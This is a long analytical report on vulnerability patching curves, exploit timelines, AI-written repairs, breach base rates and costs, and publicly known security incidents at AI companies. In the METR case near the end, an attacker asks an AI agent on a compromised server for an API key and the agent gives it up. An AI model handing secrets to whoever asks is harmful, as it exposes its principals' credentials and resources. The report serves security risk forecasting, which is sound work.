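According to Abbasi, 35% of instances were still open 28 days after KEV listing in 2025, up from 27% in 2024. (This must be a different curve from the one in the table, which covers only critical flaws and had already fallen to 33% by day 21.) About 9% of instances, or 47 million, were in a long tail that showed no sign of being fixed. Organisations closed more instances than ever, but the total workload had grown 7.7-fold in four years, from 68.7 million instances to 527.3 million.

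Abbasi concludes that no increase in staff, tools or process can close the gap and that organisations need automated patching. Qualys sells patching tools, and its figures don't fully support that conclusion. They imply that 45% of instances were open at day 28 in 2022, so 2025 was worse than 2024 but better than 2022. Organisations improved for two years in a row while the workload more than quadrupled. Qualys also acknowledges that part of the growth in the records came from covering more organisations. The median organisation in Verizon's data had 16 KEV-listed flaws to patch, up from 11, according to Zafran. That 45% increase came in a year when Qualys's total rose by 78%.

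The evidence for a limit is stronger in the first week. Qualys found that the share of critical flaws still open after seven days rose from 56% in 2022 to 63% in 2025. Verizon's analysts suggest they may have measured a "speed of light" for patching, since even the best organisations fix only 30% to 40% of KEV-listed instances in the first week after detection. IT Brew's *By the numbers* quotes the Verizon report's lead author, Alex Pinto: "'Patch faster' is not an argument anymore. It's impossible." Tod Beardsley of runZero, who used to run a vulnerability response section at CISA, takes this to mean that organisations must choose which flaws to fix first.

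Such a limit would matter less to an AI company trying to protect its model weights. If the machines that can read the weights make up 1% of the total, a company that can patch a third of its machines in a week has plenty of capacity to patch those first. The company's other machines may be patched less than average, because AI companies employ many people who use software development tools. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that, among KEV-listed flaws, those in such tools had the highest share of unpatched machines.

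Verizon's data cover November 2024 to October 2025, before the 2026 surge in published flaws. They show that patching slowed under a much smaller increase in workload, but not how organisations coped with the surge.

### Attacks that come before the patch

Attackers appear to have become much faster. Mandiant measures time to exploit from the developer's release of a patch, so a negative number means exploitation came before the patch. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* puts the average at 63 days in 2018–19, 32 in 2021–22 and 5 in 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* puts it at −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025.

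*SoK*, Lbath and colleagues' November 2026 survey of AI and vulnerability research, found no such trend in public records. The median time from a CVE record's publication to the flaw's appearance on the KEV list was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. The share of flaws listed on or before the day their record was published also showed no trend, staying between 24% and 30%.

The security company Flashpoint measures the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation. That average fell from 745 days in 2020 to 44 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Time to Exploit Plummets as N-Day Flaws Dominate*. Flashpoint's 2025 figure is 51 days higher than Mandiant's.

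| Series | Flaws it covers | Start of the clock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Flaws it tracks as exploited, many of them zero-days | Patch release | Mean fell from 63 days to −7 |
| Flashpoint | Its own list of exploited flaws, over 80% first attacked after disclosure | Disclosure | Fell from 745 days to 44 |
| Lbath and colleagues | Flaws on the KEV list within 90 days of their CVE record | CVE record | Median steady at 2 to 5 days |

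Mandiant's average depends heavily on the share of zero-days in its sample. matthewnichols (2024), in *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, reports that 97 of the 138 exploited flaws from 2023 were zero-days, meaning that attackers used them before a patch existed. Suppose attacks on zero-days start 20 days before the patch and attacks on other flaws start 30 days after it. If half the flaws are zero-days, the average is 5 days. If 70% are, it is −5 days, even though attackers are no faster at exploiting either kind. The share could rise because attackers use more zero-days or because investigators have become better at detecting them, a possibility that Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* raises.

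A mean is also sensitive to extreme cases. Qualys lists a Windows flaw that attackers used 182 days before disclosure. One such case would lower the average of 112 flaws, the size of Mandiant's 2024 sample, by about 1.6 days.

Lbath and colleagues' measure would miss many of the changes that move Mandiant's average. CISA lists a flaw only once it has a CVE number, so a flaw that attackers secretly used for two months before its record appeared is usually counted as having a delay of about zero. The 90-day limit excludes flaws that attackers took longer to start using, so the median would not fall if such cases became rarer. And the listing date is the day CISA acted, which may be some time after the first attack.

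That limit does avoid a bias that can make attackers look faster in recent years. By early 2026, nobody could have observed a flaw disclosed in 2025 being attacked for the first time after 745 days. If Flashpoint groups flaws by year of disclosure, this bias accounts for part of the decline in its figures. The bias is probably smaller for Mandiant, which found that when attackers began using a 2023 flaw only after the patch, they nearly always did so within six months.

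The most likely explanation is that attackers, or at least those investigators catch, now use more flaws before a patch exists, while the typical delay for flaws attacked soon after disclosure has changed little. Neither series is evidence that AI caused the change. Most of the decline in Mandiant's series came before 2024, while AI systems were not yet finding flaws in real software, and Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

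### What a first attack leaves out

Time to exploit measures when a(t) starts, not when most attacks arrive. Qualys studied 52 well-documented flaws and found that for 88% of them, the first attack came before the average organisation had patched. Attackers used 26 of the flaws before disclosure and three more on the day itself, so no team could have patched those in time. The 88% figure implies that the average organisation was also too late for about 17 of the other 23. Qualys concedes that the sample may favour high-profile flaws. A more important limitation is that the average organisation was probably not the first victim.

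Patching can still protect most organisations from a zero-day. The three flaws that attackers used most in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were all zero-days. One was in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups attacked it before the patch and three more afterwards. An organisation that the earlier groups had not reached could keep out the later three by patching quickly.

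AI could make these later attacks happen sooner. Lbath and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Claude Mythos Preview used public patches to write exploits for browser engines within hours. GLM-5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information public at the time. If real attackers worked this fast, most attacks could arrive while over 60% of instances were still unfixed.

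Public records don't yet show that happening. Exploit code appeared a median of 5 days after the CVE record in 2026, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025. But the 2026 figures for attacks cover only records published by mid-July, before the busiest months of the surge. Lbath and colleagues also say attackers may be using AI in ways the catalogues don't capture.

### How quickly developers write fixes

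Users can't install a fix until a developer has written and released it. Lbath and colleagues measured how long this took in 1,417 reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to developers. Among the flaws that developers fixed, the median time from the report to the fix's release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

The steady median offers limited reassurance, because the programme gives developers 120 days and many of them may simply work to that deadline. None of the sampled reports credited an AI system, so they show how long developers took to fix flaws that people found. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, the highest in the series, but the data covered only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws.

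In 2026, developers of Google's Chrome browser fixed bugs reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days, and bugs whose reports credited an AI system in 16 to 26 days. AI-assisted reports may be easier to act on if they come with a working demonstration. Part of the difference may also arise because many AI reports are recent, so the bugs that take longest to fix may not be in the median yet. Chrome has a large security team, so its speed is weak evidence of how quickly a volunteer project would fix bugs.

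Many flaws reported to other projects remain unfixed. Anthropic had sent 3,216 reports directly to outside developers by November 2026, and they had fixed 165 of them, or 5%. They had fixed 25% of another 1,871 that a security firm had reviewed first. Developers had fixed 82 of 87 reports from Google's AI system Big Sleep, whose findings people select more carefully. Some of Anthropic's reports were probably recent, and the programmes also differ in the kinds of flaws they report. An older automated system, syzbot, also produced a large backlog, with Linux kernel developers fixing only 26% of its reports within 90 days.

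A median time to fix leaves out reports that developers haven't fixed. A survival curve includes them, and for Anthropic's direct reports it would still have shown 95% unfixed. AI tools can report flaws much faster than volunteers can deal with them, so an AI company that depends on open-source software may have to write some fixes itself.

### Hosted models and released weights

AI companies distribute their models in two ways, which lead to very different patching curves. When a company hosts a model on its own servers, it can replace the faulty version for everybody at once. The share of users on the faulty version stays at 100% until the company acts, then drops almost to zero. Fixes for ordinary software rarely spread that fast, even when the software updates itself. Research cited by Lbath and colleagues covered 8.4 million vulnerable computers and found that silent updates took 27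 days to reach half the computers, while manual updates took 41.

Hosting a model removes only the wait for users to install updates. The company still has to patch its own servers, and customers have to patch any software they have built around the model. If the flaw is in the model's behaviour, the company may not be able to write a fix at all.

A company that releases a model's weights cannot recall them. It can publish a corrected version, and well-meaning users may switch to it, but anyone who prefers the old version can keep it and share it. Users can still patch the ordinary software that runs the model, with the usual delays.

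Released weights also affect whether other software gets fixed before it is attacked. A company can cut off a customer who uses its hosted model to write exploits, but nobody can cut off a user who has downloaded the model. In Anthropic's tests, the downloadable model GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came out only four months after Mythos Preview reached selected partners. Across twelve security benchmarks, Lbath and colleagues estimate that downloadable models trail closed ones by about eight months. Some organisations take longer than that to patch. A year after the disclosure of a 2023 flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR, Qualys found about 15% of vulnerable systems still unpatched.

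Any AI model relies on a lot of ordinary code. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, examined the public code of 52 language models and found 890 known flaws in the packages it used. The median time from a flaw's introduction to its disclosure was 56.2 months, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages generally. Developers fixed 68.9% of the flaws before disclosure and 28% afterwards, with a median delay of 25 days. They never fixed the remaining 3.1%.

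These delays are in the packages, not in the models' own code. Three packages (TensorFlow, Django and Ansible) account for 71% of the flaws, so the median mostly describes a few large projects. Only TensorFlow is machine-learning software; Django is for building websites and Ansible for managing servers. The 52 projects are also public code, which may differ greatly from what frontier AI companies run internally.

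The model projects were slow to react to flaws in their packages. Of the 33 that listed which package versions they needed, 25 allowed at least one version with a known flaw. When maintainers did update a package for security reasons, half the updates came within 11 days of a safe version's release. But Liu and colleagues found security-related changes in only 9 of the 52 projects, so this median leaves out the projects that never reacted.

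The 25-day delay is only about 1.5% of 56 months, so faster fixes after disclosure would barely shorten a typical flaw's lifetime. Those days are unusually dangerous, because every attacker can then learn where to look. But a state that finds such a flaw itself could have years to use it, and defenders could shorten that period only by searching for the flaw earlier.

### When an AI writes the repair

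AI can both find flaws and write fixes, which could shorten the process if the fixes work. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested this in five software environments whose flaws had no published solutions. Four contained flaws they had investigated in existing software, and they built the fifth. In one experiment, an AI defender patched the code and an AI attacker then tried to defeat the patch. The attacker could read the patch and the original exploit, if there was one. Attackers won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had submitted new code.

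The attacker also won a round if the repair failed to build or broke the program's normal functions, so the 98% is not the share of working repairs that attackers got around. Heldt and colleagues reviewed only five rounds in detail. In one, the patch stopped the original exploit, but the attacker then read the patch and found another way in. The rounds were also not independent, because the same AI sessions continued from one to the next and 49 of the 117 rounds took place in a single environment.

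Another part of the study better measures how often a patch stops one attack but leaves another open. Testers tried further exploits on code that had stopped the first one, and at least one worked in 92 of 524 cases, or 18%. Some of these cases were unfinished work that the defender might have improved. The 18% rate is higher than the 7% of incomplete fixes in the human-era study mentioned earlier, but the flaws and tests were too different to show that AI is worse.

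AI defenders did better on easier tests. Three AI systems repaired 57% to 85% of 209 published flaws when a repair only had to stop the known exploit. One of the three was better at repairing these flaws than at attacking them. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two of the five unpublished environments and lower in the other three. Agents reported a complete repair in 12 cases in these environments, but 9 of the 12 received less than full marks.

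OpenAI's figures for Defense Factory, a system that writes fixes for partner companies, look much better. Lbath and colleagues report that the partners' system rolled back only 0.53% of the fixes. But developers usually undo a fix because it causes trouble, and a fix that an attacker can bypass may cause no trouble until someone attacks it.

Failed repairs lengthen the time to a working fix. If each attempt takes 20 days and independently succeeds with probability q, the expected wait is 20/q days. This is about 22 days if 7% of repairs fail, and 40 days if half do. A company could shorten the wait by having a separate AI system attack each repair before release, so that failures are found in hours.

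### The records AI companies would need to publish

Nobody outside the frontier AI companies can plot their patching curves. That would require each company to publish when it learned of every KEV-listed flaw in its systems, when it fixed each affected machine, and how many machines were still unpatched at the end of the year. Machines that can read model weights would need their own curve, because the company-wide median could look good even if one forgotten server with access to the weights stayed unpatched. Each company would also have to search its logs for attacks that came before the fix, including any that came before the flaw became public.

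One company's results would not be enough. If a company had 16 such flaws in a year, the median in Verizon's data, and perfect logs showed no successful attacks, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate was below about 17% per flaw. If five companies pooled their results on 80 flaws and found no successful attacks, that limit would fall to about 4%, provided the flaws were independent.

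The companies could test AI-written repairs by giving a sample of them, mixed with human-written repairs for comparison, to independent attackers who had read the patches. They could count repairs that break the program separately from successful attacks. For released weights, the nearest thing to a patching curve is the share of downloads that still go to old versions. Hosting sites could publish that figure every week, although it would not include copies that users pass directly to one another.

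## How often organisations are breached, and how badly

Slow patching gives attackers more chances to break in, but a forecast also needs an estimate of how often they succeed. That estimate requires both the number of organisations that were breached and the number that could have been, and most breach reports include only the first.

### Counts without a denominator

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. The previous edition covered 12,195, according to the security company DomainTools. The total rose by about 80% in a year, but Verizon also changed how it gathers data, recruiting more contributors and collecting more cases in bulk from public extortion and espionage campaigns and from the activity of ransomware gangs.

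Verizon doesn't say how much of the increase this explains. It also counts incidents in which nobody confirmed that an outsider had obtained data, such as attacks that knock a website offline. These fell from 9,857 to roughly 9,000, so all the growth was in breaches. Bulk collection would produce this pattern, because extortion gangs advertise the data they have stolen. A real surge in data theft would too, but a British survey of almost the same period found no rise in the share of businesses affected, so better collection probably accounts for most of the 80% increase.

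Even a complete count of breaches would not show how likely an organisation is to be breached. Ransomware was present in 48% of Verizon's breaches, but in an appendix to the report the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue warns against reading this as a 48% chance of being hit. The figure is a share of only those attacks that succeeded, were noticed and reached one of Verizon's contributors. The annual chance of a ransomware breach would be about 0.5% if 1% of organisations were breached each year, and about 5% if 10% were. Verizon's margin of error for breaches, at most 0.9 percentage points, accounts for random sampling error but not for this selection.

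### Asking the firms that had nothing to report

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) surveys a representative sample of businesses, including those that noticed no attack, so it can estimate the share of all businesses that detect one. Its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous twelve months, the same as a year earlier.

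| Size of business | Number surveyed | Any breach or attack | Any cyber crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (under 10 staff) | 1,154 | 42% | 17% |
| Small (10 to 49) | 507 | 46% | 24% |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 296 | 65% | 41% |
| Large (250 or more) | 155 | 69% | 48% |

The category "breach or attack" is broad enough to include any business whose staff received a fraudulent email, and 51% of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing. Cyber crime is a narrower category, but it is also mostly phishing, and only 3% of businesses had suffered cyber crime other than phishing. Among large businesses, 7% said ransomware had targeted their devices and 3% said outsiders had got into their files or networks.

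The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), by the US research firm Cyentia Institute, uses a database of more than 150,000 incidents drawn from public records. It estimates that a typical organisation's chance of a significant incident within a year rose from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2024.

Cyentia bases that estimate only on organisations already in its database, all of which have had at least one known incident, because nobody knows how many organisations exist worldwide. It calls the estimate an upper bound and defends it by arguing that organisations prone to future incidents have probably had one before. Including an equal number of similar organisations with no known incident would lower the chance from 9.3% to 4.7%.

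The averages also combine opposite trends. The risk more than doubled for smaller firms but fell for those with annual revenue above $100 billion. Cyentia reports the fall as 50% in its summary but as a third in its main text. It mentions larger security budgets as one possible cause, which would support the view that companies can buy security, but it has no data on the cause.

### Whether breaches are becoming more common

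*Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2015) found no increase in the size or frequency of US data breaches over the decade from 2005, contrary to the common belief that both were rising. The data were 2,253 breaches with a known number of exposed records, taken from a public list kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit.

Breach sizes fitted a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. Most breaches are therefore fairly small, and a few are enormous. The number of breaches per day fitted a negative binomial distribution, in which events cluster more than independent events would.

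When breach sizes are heavy-tailed, a run of record-breaking breaches can occur without any trend. Even if nothing changes for ten years, the largest breach has a 20% chance of falling in the last two. Edwards and colleagues concluded that heavy tails explained the increases that had attracted attention. Their model gave only a 31% chance of a US breach of at least 10 million records in the following year.

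Later data do show an increase. Cyentia counted about 450 publicly reported incidents a quarter in 2008 and about 3,000 in 2024. The count levelled off from 2013 and began climbing again around 2019, as ransomware spread. Most of the growth therefore came after the earlier study ended.

The two sources still disagree about 2008 to 2013, when Cyentia's count was already rising. Cyentia attributes that rise partly to new laws that made organisations disclose breaches, and its database also includes many kinds of incident that expose no personal records. The share of UK businesses reporting a breach or attack fell from 50% in the 2023/24 survey to 43% in the 2024/25 survey. Breaches probably became more common after 2019, but none of these sources supports a steady growth rate that a forecaster could extrapolate.

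### What a typical breach costs

Headlines usually give the average cost of a breach, which IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts at $4.99 million, a record. Studies that report the median find much smaller losses. Sasha Romanosky's *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (2016), a study of more than 12,000 incidents, found that a typical one cost the company less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of its annual revenue. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) gives a median of $83,000, based on US insurance claims from 2019 to 2025.

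The median depends mainly on which incidents are in the sample. Cyentia compared its own records with 2024 incidents that the company Feedly had gathered from current reporting, much of it in the media.

| Source | Incidents covered | Median loss | Extreme loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | Each business's most disruptive breach or attack | £0 | £4,000 (top 5%) |
| Verizon | Insurance claims with a recorded loss | $83,000 | $5 million (top 2.5%) |
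| Cyentia | Public records with a known loss, 2015–2024 | $603,000 | $32 million (top 5%) |
| Feedly, in Cyentia's study | Current reporting, 2024 | $28.5 million | $787 million (top 5%) |

An estimate of the typical loss based on breaches in the news would be 47 times higher than one based on Cyentia's records, and the typical business in the survey lost nothing.

Losses seem to have grown. In the insurance data, the median loss rose by 80% between 2019 and 2024, while consumer prices rose by about 23%. Cyentia reports a much larger increase, from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024. But elsewhere the same study gives a median of $950,000 for the losses recorded for 2024, which would make the increase fivefold instead of fifteenfold.

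### Why the average misleads

Verizon's analysts deliberately left the average loss out of their study, saying only that it was in the seven figures. It was therefore at least 12 times the median and larger than about nine in ten of the losses. In Cyentia's data for 2015 to 2024, the average loss is $14 million, 23 times the median.

A log-normal curve shows what this implies for the worst cases. Its spread, σ, follows from the median and the level that 5% of losses exceed:

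σ = ln($32 million / $603,000) / 1.645 ≈ 2.41.

The average on this curve is the median times exp(σ²/2), or about $11 million, reasonably close to the actual average of $14 million. One loss in a hundred exceeds about $166 million, and one in a thousand exceeds about $1 billion. The costliest 1% of incidents account for roughly half of all the money lost. A company that set aside the average loss could cover only about one seventy-fifth of a one-in-a-thousand loss.

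Even that case depends on the choice of curve. Under a power law, another common model of heavy tails, the share of losses above x is proportional to x^−α. If α is 0.7, a value chosen for illustration, and 5% of losses again exceed $32 million, the one-in-a-thousand loss is about $8.6 billion. This curve has no finite average, so if real losses followed it, their average would tend to keep rising as more cases were recorded. The two curves differ most for the largest losses, where there are the fewest cases to show which curve fits better.

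The largest losses are just as uneven. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020), an edition devoted to such losses, found 103 events between 2015 and 2019, with a total cost of $18 billion. The median was $47 million, but five events cost more than $1 billion each. The 2017 NotPetya malware campaign caused nearly a fifth of the total cost.

These curves can't be used to estimate the cost of a theft of model weights. The closest category in Cyentia's data is system intrusion, where the 90th-percentile loss fell from $221 million in 2008 to $7.4 million in 2024, but these figures mostly cover direct costs to the victim, such as investigation, lost revenue and lawsuits. If a thief used a stolen model to attack other people, those people's losses would not appear in the data.

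### Five companies and five definitions

Surveys report p, the share of companies with at least one event in a year, while the forecasting formula given earlier needs the rate r. For one company over one year, that formula gives p = 1 − exp(−r), so

r = −ln(1 − p).

The share (p) of large UK businesses with "any breach or attack" is 0.69, which gives a rate (r) of 1.17 a year. When p is small, r is almost equal to it, so a share of 3% gives a rate of 0.030 a year.

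Cyentia finds that firms with revenue of $10 billion to $100 billion are about 2.5 times as likely as the median firm to have an incident. Applying that multiple to the 9.3% figure gives a 23% chance of an incident each year, or a rate of 0.26 incidents a year. Among firms with revenue above $10 billion, 5% of known losses exceed $266 million. If a loss above that amount counts as serious, the rate of serious losses is 0.05 × 0.26, or about 0.013 a year.

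The table applies each definition to five large technology companies. The first four rows use DSIT's figures for large businesses, and the last uses Cyentia's.

| Event | Share of firms per year | Rate r | At least one of five, in one year | At least one of five, in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach or attack | 69% | 1.17 | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| Any cyber crime | 48% | 0.65 | 96% | over 99.9% |
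| Ransomware targets the firm's devices | 7% | 0.073 | 30% | 66% |
| Outsiders get into files or networks | 3% | 0.030 | 14% | 37% |
| Loss above $266 million | 1.3% | 0.013 | 6% | 18% |

The one-year forecast falls from near certainty to 6% with no change in how secure the companies are. A prediction that "an AI company will be breached next year" could refer to any of these rows.

The lower rows are also much less certain than they look. Three per cent of 155 large businesses is about five firms, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 7%, and the one-year forecast from 5% to 30%. The last row may be too high, because it starts from Cyentia's upper bound and because big losses are more likely to become public. But few firms in either source attract attackers as capable as those a frontier AI company faces.

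The formula's assumption of a constant rate is also a problem. At 1.17 events a year, hardly any firm would be hit every week, yet 29% of the affected businesses in DSIT's survey reported breaches or attacks at least weekly. Some firms are evidently far more exposed than others. If outsiders got into the same 3% of large firms every year and never into the rest, the chance that at least one of the five companies was broken into over three years would stay at 14% instead of rising to 37%. A survey would have to follow the same firms from year to year to show how often the same ones are hit again.

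### What the records leave out

Firms can report only the breaches they notice. DSIT suggests that small businesses may report fewer partly because they monitor their systems less closely, so some of the difference between small and large firms may be due to detection. Better detection can also make an improving company look worse. Suppose a company suffers ten intrusions and detects three, then improves its defences and monitoring so that it suffers six and detects five. Its recorded breaches rise by two thirds, although it suffers fewer intrusions. Breaches by spies are the most likely to be missing from these records, because spies stay hidden the longest.

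Disclosure laws affect which detected breaches become public. Cyentia finds an unusually high number of incidents among public bodies and attributes this to stricter disclosure rules. The median loss from accidental disclosures and insider misuse fell from about $150,000 in 2008 to $6,900 in 2024, probably because organisations now have to report small mistakes. Breach-notification laws mostly protect personal data, so a theft of model weights alone might not trigger them, although a listed company may have to tell its investors.

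Insurers have a better denominator for calculating breach rates than almost anyone, because they know how many policies they have sold. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) charts claims per 100 US policies from 2020 to 2025. But most of the detailed data stays private. CyberAcuView, the industry body that supplied the claims for Verizon's study, shares pooled data with insurers that contribute their own.

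Insurance data also distort both small and large losses. Of the 69,683 claims in the study, 38,181 had a recorded payout. Verizon's analysts left out claims with neither a payout nor money set aside, because those losses could have been anything below the deductible. Leaving them out raises the median. Large losses are understated because an insurer never pays more than the policy's limit. Claims involving attacks or crippling bugs in widely used software made up 2% of the total, and the top 2.5% of them exceeded $100 million, but those amounts were coverage limits rather than the victims' full losses.

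When organisations share a supplier, one compromise can breach many of them at once. Verizon found that 48% of breaches involved a third party such as a software supplier or service provider, a share 60% higher than the year before. NotPetya spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and harmed companies around the world. The 2021 edition of Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* examined the 50 largest incidents that affected many organisations at once. Insiders or third parties caused or contributed to 34 of them, and those 34 accounted for 99% of the recorded losses.

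Suppose, as an extreme case, that each of the five companies has a 3% annual risk of intrusion, and half of that risk comes from one supplier whose failure would expose them all. The chance that at least one company is hit in a year falls from 14% to about 9%, but the chance that all five are hit in the same year rises from about 1 in 41 million to 1.5%. An insurer that covered all five would gain little protection from spreading its policies among them.

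### Building a rate from its parts

The alternative to a single base rate mentioned earlier, which estimates the parts of an attack separately, comes from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. In each one,

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

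Murray and colleagues first estimated baselines for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They used historical rates, mostly from the two or three years before attackers widely adopted AI, and generalised from individual cases where they had no totals. The figures came from government agencies, police, security companies and the specialist press, so they share many of the biases of the breach record. One expert reviewed each baseline, and Murray and colleagues usually accepted the corrections.

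To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so an attack with eight stages and an 80% chance at each succeeds 17% of the time. If the chance at each stage is 90%, it succeeds 43% of the time. An expert who is slightly too optimistic about every stage can therefore badly misjudge the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

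Nine experts then estimated how AI changes each part of one scenario, given the hardest tasks it can complete on two hacking benchmarks. They did this in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Language models playing experts made the estimates for the other eight scenarios. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of 2025 raised the estimated risk above the baseline. The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. The numbers of attackers and attempts are also the hardest to get from breach records, which mostly omit failed attacks.

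Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They had no suitable benchmark for how well AI deceives people, so they used the hacking benchmarks as a rough substitute. They expressed all harm in dollars, although they acknowledge that cyberattacks can also cause psychological harm and deaths. For the most capable attackers, whose methods are often unknown, they estimated only broad stages to avoid speculative detail.

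None of the nine scenarios involves the theft of AI model weights. The closest is state espionage against defence companies, government facilities and communications networks. The model also treats each stage of an attack as a complete success or a complete failure, so it cannot represent an intruder who leaves with only part of the data. An AI company's most valuable research insights might fit in a few kilobytes, so a partial theft could be almost as damaging as a complete one.

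## What has happened to AI companies so far

At least one partial theft of this kind from an AI company is publicly known. Early in 2023 an outsider got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work, and took details about the design of the company's technology. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, from the New York Times. According to the newspaper, executives kept it private because the intruder had taken no customer data, and did not tell the FBI because they believed the intruder was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

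One way to judge whether such cases resemble ordinary breaches is whether they could have happened to a company that sold ordinary software. This one clearly could have, since any company's internal forum can be breached.

### Suppliers, contractors and staff

In March 2026 Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent, by mistakenly including a file in a public release. Anthropic blamed human error and said no customer data had leaked. The code was valuable to competitors, but it did not include the weights of the models the agent uses.

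The same month, attackers inserted code that steals credentials into LiteLLM, a free component that lets a program use many companies' AI models. Mercor, a startup that hires specialists to produce training data for AI companies, said it was one of thousands of companies affected. This is the same supply-chain problem as Log4j or NotPetya, but a supplier like Mercor may hold information about how several competing AI companies train their models.

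In April, unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. They got in through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic announced the model. They could run the model but did not obtain a copy. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions the case as one of several in which AI companies controlled their restricted models less tightly than outsiders assumed.

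A model restricted to trusted partners is only as secure as those partners' logins. If a developer gives access to 50 organisations and each independently has a 2% annual chance of letting a stranger in, the chance that at least one does within a year is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%.

TechSpot reported the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had seen no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and the case is still before the courts.

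### A stolen key and $600,000 of free credits

The most fully documented theft happened to METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, often before their release, and so holds confidential information from several AI companies. METR (2026) reports that an attacker stole one of its keys in March 2026 and used it to run publicly available models for three weeks. The usage would have cost about $600,000, but the models' developer had given METR the credits for free.

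A researcher had left the key on a personal server, behind an app that an AI had written. A flaw in the app silently switched off its login check, so for several days anyone on the internet could get in. METR suspects that the attacker was searching newly registered websites for hastily built AI apps that might hold such keys. The attacker asked an AI agent on the server for the key, and the agent revealed it. This way of getting a key is new, but the attacker also gained lasting access to the server and would probably have found the key without the agent's help.

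METR failed to notice almost $30,000 of extra usage a day because it often runs very large tests and was used to seeing spurious error messages. It was also not paying for the credits, so no bill arrived and no spending limit stopped the attacker. The attacker went unnoticed for three weeks, longer than the 14-day median for intruders in Mandiant's 2025 cases. Other organisations that use AI models heavily may also miss thefts, because usage that would stand out in a small company's accounts can look normal in theirs.

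In May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to gain access to frontier models. The hackers made heavy use of AI agents to search for flaws and tried to trick staff into giving up their logins. Around the same time, METR had accidentally opened a route from a public website to unpublished data, some of it about non-public models. The hackers tried that route in passing, but METR found no evidence that they discovered the flaw. METR took the service offline as a precaution and restored it a few days later without noticing the problem. It learned of the flaw from an independent researcher, who received a bounty.

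### Twelve hours at Anthropic

In October 2026, AI agents run by the startup Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. Former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting body, founded Cathedral, which sells AI security tools to companies and the government. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Washington Post, gives the fullest account of both sides.

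Cathedral's agents, working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, exploited flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and many other companies buy for administration and sales. The agents gained access to meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and Slack conversations about advanced AI models. Cathedral described the result as a wake-up call for American companies, because weaknesses in everyday business software had been enough to endanger one of the most advanced of them.

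Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with its models, its AI systems' code or the model weights. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum, as good research practice requires.

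Each company had a business reason to favor its own account, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic depends on customers' trust. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the Post's request and told the newspaper that the researchers had found a significant problem. He thought that outside applications connected to a company's systems are a risk everywhere, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

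凤凰网 reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. This detail matters more for forecasting than the 12 hours. If it is right, the 12-hour figure leaves out the failed part of the attack, and Anthropic's software withstood an attacker who got through a supplier's software within hours. That supports the view that a company can pay to secure what it builds, but also that attackers will find another way in. Dean expected research secrets to leak through Slack conversations about advanced models, among other places, so an intruder with worse intentions might not have needed the weights to do serious harm.

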